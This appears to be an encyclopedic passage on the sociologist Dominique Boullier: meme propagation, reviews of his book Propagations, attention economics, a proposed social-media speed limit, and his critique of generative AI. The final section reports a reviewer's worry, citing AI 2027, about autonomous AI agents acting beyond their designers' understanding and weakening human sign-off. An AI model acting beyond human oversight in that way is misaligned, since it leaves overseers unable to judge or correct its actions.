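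At Cerisy, Boullier compared #MeToo with #MyHarveyWeinstein and the French #balancetonporc ("squeal on your pig"), both of which had appeared a few days earlier. Their wording is a plausible reason why they differed in success. People could join in with #MeToo by writing just those two words, while the French hashtag invited them to expose an aggressor. But the hashtags also had different senders and audiences, and three cases are too few to separate the effect of the wording from that of other factors.

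Boullier acknowledges this kind of limit. He calls research confined to one platform "methodological platformism", and accepts it if the researcher is open about what it leaves out. A study of #MeToo on Twitter would explain how the meme spread there, and would leave the origins of the wider controversy to others. He compares Twitter and memes to the fruit flies that geneticists breed, which are useful because they reproduce fast and are easy to observe, though they are not typical animals. He wants to test any pattern found on Twitter against other collections, including material things. His example is the computer screen, whose horizontal shape comes from painting, although a vertical one would suit web pages better.

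More fundamentally, Boullier suspects that nobody can calculate which feature of a meme triggered its spread. A researcher can describe the curve of that spread, whether a short burst or low activity that lasts for years, and can break the meme down into its features. But people enjoy changing a meme's picture while keeping its meaning, so a feature that worked once has no fixed form to look for next time.

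Another reason for caution is that a difference too small to notice at the start can decide whether a meme becomes widely known. If each post leads on average to 1.1 new ones, 100 posts in the first round become about 670 per round after 20 more rounds. If the average is 0.9, only about 12 remain. This is a serious limit for a theory that gives messages their own power to act, because that power ought to show most clearly at the trigger.

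### *Propagations* and its reviewers

The 2023 book takes the theory well beyond social media. Its first part covers viruses, objects, culture, financial value, rumours and crowds, and borrows methods from the disciplines that study them. Darwin's theory of evolution connects these chapters. Things vary as people copy them, and some variants survive better than others.

In the chapter on epidemics, Boullier uses the influenza pandemic of 1918–19 to derive three requirements for studying any propagation: a setting that favours it, an entity that circulates, and instruments that can trace it. Troop movements and crowded army camps provided the setting. The entity was harder to identify. The German bacteriologist Richard Pfeiffer had wrongly blamed a bacterium in 1892, and Boullier says the proof that influenza was viral came only with electron microscopes in the 1940s. He concludes that researchers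 can measure something very precisely and still be tracing the wrong thing, a risk that also applies to studies of hashtags.

The search for an epidemic's origin can mislead, as it did with AIDS. Investigators looking for a "patient zero" in the United States settled on Gaëtan Dugas, but a 2016 analysis of old blood samples showed that the virus had been spreading there earlier. Boullier thinks that mutations usually teach more than origins do. He also points out that fear of AIDS spread alongside the virus but by different routes, so an epidemic can require separate investigations of the disease and the fear of it.

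The second part of the book treats Twitter as an open-air laboratory, and the last part discusses how governments should act when things spread. In a review for the Mexican journal *Polis*, Lorenzen Martiny (2024) identifies two principles, which are to monitor closely enough to catch early signals and to cut the chain of contagion. Boullier argues that decriminalising drugs could break the chain that runs from customers to dealers, income and weapons.

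Reviewers welcomed the book's range but wanted a clearer theory. In *Compte-rendu de l'ouvrage de Dominique Boullier*, a review in *Réseaux*, Demory (2023) praises Boullier's respect for rival traditions but finds some of the arguments repetitive, and asks for a more formal sequel with a research programme that others could carry out. In *A new paradigm for thinking about phenomena generated by the digital revolution*, Bakis asks what social scientists add to epidemiology, and whether they should describe a propagation without asking about its causes and social consequences.

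Boullier partly answers Bakis by arguing that people interpret a message before they pass it on, so somebody has to study its meaning, and epidemiologists have no methods for that. But he doubts that calculation will work for this part of the theory.

Lorenzen Martiny also objects that Boullier hardly uses the large literature on migration, even though he says that migration can spread in the same way. Lorenzen Martiny adds that Boullier concentrates on crises, although some propagations are welcome, such as a correction that quickly ends a false story.

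The most damaging criticism, from Lorenzen Martiny, is that the book gives too little space to bias in digital traces and never mentions the digital divide. Older people, small children and the poor participate less or differently online, and the gaps vary from country to country. Traceability cannot correct for this, because researchers can only follow people who leave traces. The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 had the same problem despite its two million replies.

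### Habitèle: an envelope for digital life

While in Lausanne, Boullier also worked on the idea of the "habitèle", his word for the envelope of data and connections that people carry, chiefly through the mobile phone. He built the term on the French words *habit* (clothing), *habitacle* (the cabin of a vehicle) and *habitat*, each of which refers to something that creates an interior around a person. In his interview with Stream, he says the car succeeded partly because it is a private bubble that drivers can arrange to their taste, and that public transport struggles to replace it for the same reason.

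Boullier distinguishes between lodging and inhabiting. A hotel guest lodges, because the guest can't alter the room much and the room hardly changes the guest. People inhabit a place when they change it over time and it changes their habits in turn. He thinks people only lodge on digital platforms. Google's results feel personal, but they depend on algorithms that users know nothing about, and platforms reuse what people post for purposes they don't fully know. More apps and faster connections won't make platforms habitable, just as bricks and furniture alone don't make a house.

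Boullier contrasts the envelope with the network because they imply different positions for the observer. To map a network, somebody has to look at the world from outside, but people live inside it and need some control over what reaches them. He told Gilbert and colleagues that by thinking almost only in networks, "we have dissolved" any idea of the envelope, and with it the institution. This returns to his 1988 argument that connecting people doesn't give them a place.

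Boullier also draws a political contrast, associating networks with globalisation and envelopes with protectionism, though he grants that this is too simple. Following the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, he compares a good envelope to an immune system, which regulates exchanges with the outside. He says that refusing every exchange would be fatal.

The habitèle therefore concerns how propagation reaches people. Boullier observes that people on the metro sit in separate bubbles, heads down and earphones in, yet their phones vibrate with the same notifications at the same moment. Their envelopes keep out the other passengers but let in whatever is spreading. He says that users should share control of a better envelope, but does not otherwise specify what it would look like. In 2019 he was still planning a book on the subject.

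## Books and positions on platforms and AI

Boullier is professor emeritus at Sciences Po and a member of its Centre for European Studies and Comparative Politics (CEE). He still held that title in September 2026, according to *La domination par l’IA*, Marshall's review of his 2025 book *Déshumanités numériques*. The book's title plays on the French for "digital humanities".

The book began as a plan for a new edition of his textbook, *Sociologie du numérique* ("Sociology of digital technology"), published in 2016 and again in 2019. Boullier explains in the introduction that events overtook him when Elon Musk bought Twitter, ChatGPT appeared, and hybrid war, with its mix of sabotage and disinformation, spread in Europe.

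The textbook had dated quickly before. When Gilbert and colleagues interviewed Boullier in 2019, Gilbert remarked that a second edition after three years was an example of the permanent change that Boullier analyses. Gilbert also noted an irony in Boullier's analysis, that the machines keep changing while the promise behind them stays the same.

Boullier blamed the haste on programmers' habit of writing code before anyone has specified or approved a project, and of treating the dominant opinion in the group as a decision. Internet engineers have a slogan for this, "rough consensus and running code". He thinks Mark Zuckerberg has added a third stage, the apology. Boullier contrasts this with the invention of trains, cars and aeroplanes, although early car makers and aviators also built first and got their rules later.

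### Media warming

In *Comment sortir de l’emprise des réseaux sociaux* ("How to escape the hold of social media"), Boullier (2020) calls what platforms have done to public life "media warming", by analogy with global warming. He thinks advice to disconnect does as little about platforms as turning off the tap while brushing one's teeth does about the political choices that exhausted natural resources.

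Boullier starts from the attention economy, the business of capturing people's attention and selling it, mainly to advertisers. The nineteenth-century psychologist Théodule Ribot distinguished the intensity of attention from its duration, and held that people can hardly sustain both at once without exhausting themselves. Notifications accustom people to intense, brief attention. Public debate needs longer-lasting attention, because people take time to revise their initial beliefs. Boullier therefore worries less about the amount of information than about its rhythm.

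Boullier borrows from Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, the idea that a medium matters for how it synchronises people, regardless of its content. A whole country used to watch the same evening news. Followers of football, Zen and literature now read different things, but alerts interrupt them all at the same rhythm. People who stay off social networks are still exposed to this rhythm through journalists and conversations in the village bar.

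Since the mid-2000s, Boullier has sorted attention into four kinds, according to whether people hold on to their ties and habits or break with them, and whether they seek certainty or accept uncertainty:

| | Detachment | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty** | Alert | Immersion |
| **Certainty** | Projection | Loyalty |

Religions and national radio stations hold attention by building loyalty, while a phone notification captures it with an alert. Boullier doesn't object to alerts themselves, but he argues that platforms have expanded them so much that they crowd out long-term tasks, useful routines and the immersion that caring for someone requires.

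The retweet button is his main example. Until November 2009, a Twitter user who wanted to pass on a message had to type "RT" and the sender's name in front of it. The button reduced this to a click, with no pause to consider whether the message was worth passing on. According to figures Boullier quotes from the analytics company Sysomos, users retweeted only 6% of tweets, but they made 92% of those retweets within the first hour. Twitter also chose its "trending topics" by speed and novelty rather than total popularity, which gave more exposure to whatever people were reacting to fastest.

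Boullier writes that people who share links on Twitter haven't read 59% of them. In the 2016 study he cites, Maksym Gabielkov and colleagues measured clicks on tweeted links to news sites and found that 59% of the links received none. Someone can read an article on a newspaper's site and then tweet it without clicking the tweeted link, so the figure can't show what sharers have read.

Twitter's own experiment, in which a small obstacle appeared to change behaviour, is better evidence for his argument. In June 2020, the company began asking people who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. That September, it reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the question.

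### Vanity metrics and the money behind them

Vanity metrics are the public counts of views, likes and shares on social media. *Médiologie de la vanité en ligne* (Boullier, 2022) compares them with opinion polls. A pollster adds up a thousand answers, and respondents get no feedback on their own. A like concerns one post, goes straight back to the person who posted it, and is visible to everyone else.

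People learn from this feedback what to publish. Boullier includes himself, since the post that drew the most comments on his blog was about the fall of Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the head of the International Monetary Fund whom New York police arrested in 2011. The count doesn't measure effort or quality, so a long post may get no more likes than an emoji on the same subject. When Twitter's management explained in May 2022 how they estimated the number of fake accounts, Musk replied with a turd emoji. It got 56,000 likes in a day, far more than a video statement by Hugo Duminil-Copin, the French mathematician who won a Fields Medal that July. Musk's enormous following explains some of that gap, but the counter shows only the total number of likes.

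Boullier thinks shocking content spreads best under these conditions. He told Gilbert and colleagues that false news spreads fast because it shocks people, not because it is false. He was drawing on the 2018 Twitter study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, who found that false stories were more novel than true ones and that replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Those findings fit his explanation, although the researchers did not test experimentally whether shock caused the sharing.

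Platform companies themselves seem to think the counters matter. For several months, Facebook tested hiding them from everyone but the account holder. YouTube stopped showing dislike counts publicly after organised groups used dislikes to attack videos.

Boullier says platforms keep people in this state because of advertising. Google began selling advertisements against search words in 2000 and auctioning them in 2002, and Facebook opened a marketplace in 2009 where brands could manage their own bids. Advertisers pay for a prediction of what someone will do, which platforms make from traces of what that person has already done. A member who logs in rarely and only looks at friends' posts leaves few traces and is worth little. Platforms therefore have a reason to make everyone react, and people react more often when they deliberate less. Boullier adds that only the platforms learn from all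 this. They measure the results of the advertisements they sell and tell brands little about how their algorithms work.

He also sees a link with financial speculation. His model is John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces they expect other readers to pick. Investors likewise buy what they expect other investors to want, so a start-up can attract money by sending the right signals before it has any customers. A YouTuber similarly tries to guess what will excite an audience. This part of the account is looser than the part about advertising, because the likeness between YouTubers and traders is mostly an analogy, while an advertising auction gives a platform a direct reason to keep people clicking. Boullier warns against looking for one general cause of something so large.

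### A speed limit for social media

In 2020 Boullier proposed a speed limit under which a person could publish one post, share one item, give one like and write one comment on each platform every 24 hours. The platform's code would block anything more, and a dashboard like the gauges in a video game would show users what they had left.

Boullier imagines a morning under these rules, which are meant to make users think before they react. A colleague has written an excellent post, but Boullier has used up his Facebook share and must wait until evening, when he may have found something better. A Breton friend has posted a very funny video about versions of the gavotte, a folk dance. Boullier decides not to use a day's allowance on it and emails it to a few people who will enjoy it.

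The comparison with driving comes from his research on road safety. Police in England told him that narrow, winding roads between hedges made drivers slow down for fear of damaging their cars. But he credits legal speed limits with most of the fall in deaths and injuries. Online, he would start with a voluntary indicator and move to compulsion if people ignored it.

Boullier denies that this would restrict free speech, since anyone could still publish anything, only later. He expects people to cheat by buying accounts and using private groups, and accepts that enthusiasts would keep their own fast circuits, just as some drivers go fast on private tracks.

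Nobody has tried the scheme at scale, and it might not work as intended. People with one share a day might save it for a careful article, or use it on whatever made them angriest. The limit would also affect users unequally. One post a day from an account with millions of followers still reaches millions, while someone with 50 friends depends on other people's shares to reach many more.

He doubted that platforms funded by advertising would slow themselves down, so he also wanted to break them up. Google would lose YouTube, Facebook would lose Instagram and WhatsApp, and both would have to separate from their advertising sales. He even proposed expropriating Google's search engine and running it with public or cooperative funding. He admitted that Europe by itself could hardly impose this on American companies.

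In *Social Media Reset*, a policy brief for a Sciences Po chair on digital governance and sovereignty, Boullier (2024) argued to regulators that governments had failed to curb the harm from social media because they misunderstood propagation. He said they should make the rhythm of propagation a central target of policy and bring in experts to define standards for interfaces.

The measures in *Déshumanités numériques* are more varied. Marshall lists these:

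- slow down reposting and the effect of vanity metrics
- ban automatic scrolling
- control short formats and others that may encourage addictive behaviour
- separate advertising clearly from information
- give users dashboards, with warnings about how long and how often they use a service
- treat platforms as media, with editorial and legal responsibility
- develop open-source software and collective control on the model of Wikipedia

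Editorial responsibility is in tension with his earlier defence of the speed limit. In 2020 he preferred controlling rhythm to policing content, because policing content can endanger journalists and free expression. A company that is liable for its users' posts has a strong reason to check or block them, so a law of this kind would need to limit what a platform must answer for.

Marshall sees another tension in the dashboards, because Boullier asks users to take back control of their habits while saying that platforms are designed to take away their capacity for control and deliberation. This objection applies to a warning that users can dismiss, but less to a ban on automatic scrolling or to the daily limit he proposed in 2020 because he expected self-restraint to fail.

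Marshall also doubts that Wikipedia can be a general model for social networks, commercial platforms and AI infrastructure, whose functions and incentives are very different. The criticism is fair, because Wikipedia's editors have to settle their arguments to produce a single article, while people arguing on a social network don't have to produce anything together. But Wikipedia does show that a very large site can run without advertising, which is enough to support Boullier's narrower proposal of a cooperative search engine.

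### Decision aids and decisions

Boullier's concern with AI in organisations predates ChatGPT. In March 2018 he gave a conference paper in Lausanne on "re-embedding" AI in how organisations make decisions. The term comes from Karl Polanyi, an economic historian who described how markets became detached from the social rules around them. Boullier thinks calculation has become detached in the same way. In his view, it runs in its own loops, nobody can be sure of interpreting the results, and no organisation fits them into its procedures.

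Gilbert raised the case of Parcoursup, the platform that handles applications to French universities. Rejected applicants asked for the reasons and, after many requests, received a hundred pages of code. A person did sign the decisions. Boullier replied that the law must distinguish a calculation that helps someone decide from a decision that someone has validated.

He also supported the lawyer Alain Bensoussan's proposal to give robots legal personality, citing India and New Zealand, which had given rivers that status. He said that only this would allow responsibility to be assigned to the right party. Actor-network theory, which treats non-humans as able to act, had prepared him for the idea.

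The rivers are an imperfect precedent for robots, because a river's legal personality lets its guardians sue polluters, whereas victims would want to sue the robot itself. A robot has no money unless the law requires someone to insure it. Without such a rule, its legal personality might protect the company that built it from liability. The distinction between advice and validated decisions is more useful, since it identifies the person or office that signed.

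In the same interview, he complained that Google had become an answer engine instead of a search engine. He said it puts an answer at the top of the page without showing that people disagree about it, and users accept it without further thought. He also said that Google doesn't give the source, although these answers normally carry a link. These complaints make up much of his later criticism of generative AI.

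### Plausible answers

In *Déshumanités numériques*, Boullier prefers symbolic AI to generative AI, which produces text, images or code from patterns learned in large bodies of data. In symbolic AI, people write down facts and rules and a program reasons from them, so a tax program, for example, can list the rules it applied. A large language model has learned which words tend to go together and doesn't hold a set of true statements that anyone could inspect.

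According to Marshall, Boullier concludes that a plausible answer is not established knowledge. He fears that if people made this probabilistic method *the* procedure for establishing what is known, it would damage scientific integrity and end in a worldwide failure to govern the infrastructure of knowledge. He also expects generative AI to flatten differences of culture, language and point of view.

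Boullier also argues that people learn by getting lost, following dead ends and finding out that they were wrong, which takes time. He thinks a ready answer removes the desire to explore, and that people who stop exploring gradually hand over their judgement and come to depend on the machine. Marshall reports this as reasoning and mentions no experiments with learners. Tests would need to separate students who use a model to skip the work from those who use it to check their own attempts.

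In *Sommet IA*, an article written for the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and published in the French online review AOC, Boullier (2025) called on Europe to "secede" from the opaque, purely probabilistic AI of other powers. He wanted Europe to build systems on semantics, meaning explicit representations of what things mean, and so regain control over the sense of what AI produces. He pointed out that semantics was already used "clandestinely" in annotation, where people label data for training. He also called large language models a provisional moment in the history of AI, which would make Europe's supposed lag an illusion. It is not yet clear whether that forecast is right, and Europe would take a risk by relying on it. Marshall observes that the models had made further giant leaps in the ten months after the book came out.

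Mathematics is a hard test for his claim about knowledge, because a reader can check a proof without trusting its author. A language model can write a proof for Lean, a program that checks each step against explicit logical rules. If Lean accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, even though the model reached the proof through statistical patterns.

Systems that learn from statistical patterns have therefore produced new, established knowledge, so it is no longer true that they offer only plausible text. Boullier's narrower point still holds, because mathematicians don't accept the theorem for sounding right. His earlier positions suggest he could reply that Lean, itself a symbolic system, supplies the validation he asks for, though he is not known to have made this argument. He would also have to concede that the generative system finds the proof and the symbolic one only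 checks it, which weakens the case for choosing one over the other.

Few subjects have a proof checker like Lean. No program can certify an account of why a rumour spread, and even in mathematics someone still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. A proof checker doesn't settle the worry about learning either, because a student may be even more tempted to stop exploring when the answer is reliably correct.

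Marshall thinks Boullier treats generative AI as too uniform, especially when he describes a public sphere saturated with machine-made content. She argues that a language model, if its output is checked, can summarise a sensitive situation with less political slant than some sources on social media, though she concedes that few researchers say so yet. She compares the models with ideological YouTube channels and podcasts, which is a low standard, and a moderate summary can still be wrong. Still, she identifies a use that Boullier's general description leaves out.

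Marshall's main objection is that Boullier leaves out AI agents. He still sees generative AI chiefly as a machine for producing content, which people can understand and judge. She points to systems that plan, act and share what they learn in ways their designers can't fully interpret. She cites warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which increasingly autonomous systems contribute to AI research. Boullier asks what people lose by using technology, while Marshall asks what happens when they no longer understand the system that reasons and acts for them. She calls his outlook a "classic" anthropocentrism.

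The charge is odd, since Boullier has argued for decades that non-humans act, and his earlier work partly answers it. If an agent places an order or rejects an applicant, under his 2019 distinction an organisation must say whether the agent was advising or deciding, and who validated the result. Marshall raises a difficulty with the next step, when the person who signs can't follow the reasoning and the signature no longer proves that anyone has judged it.
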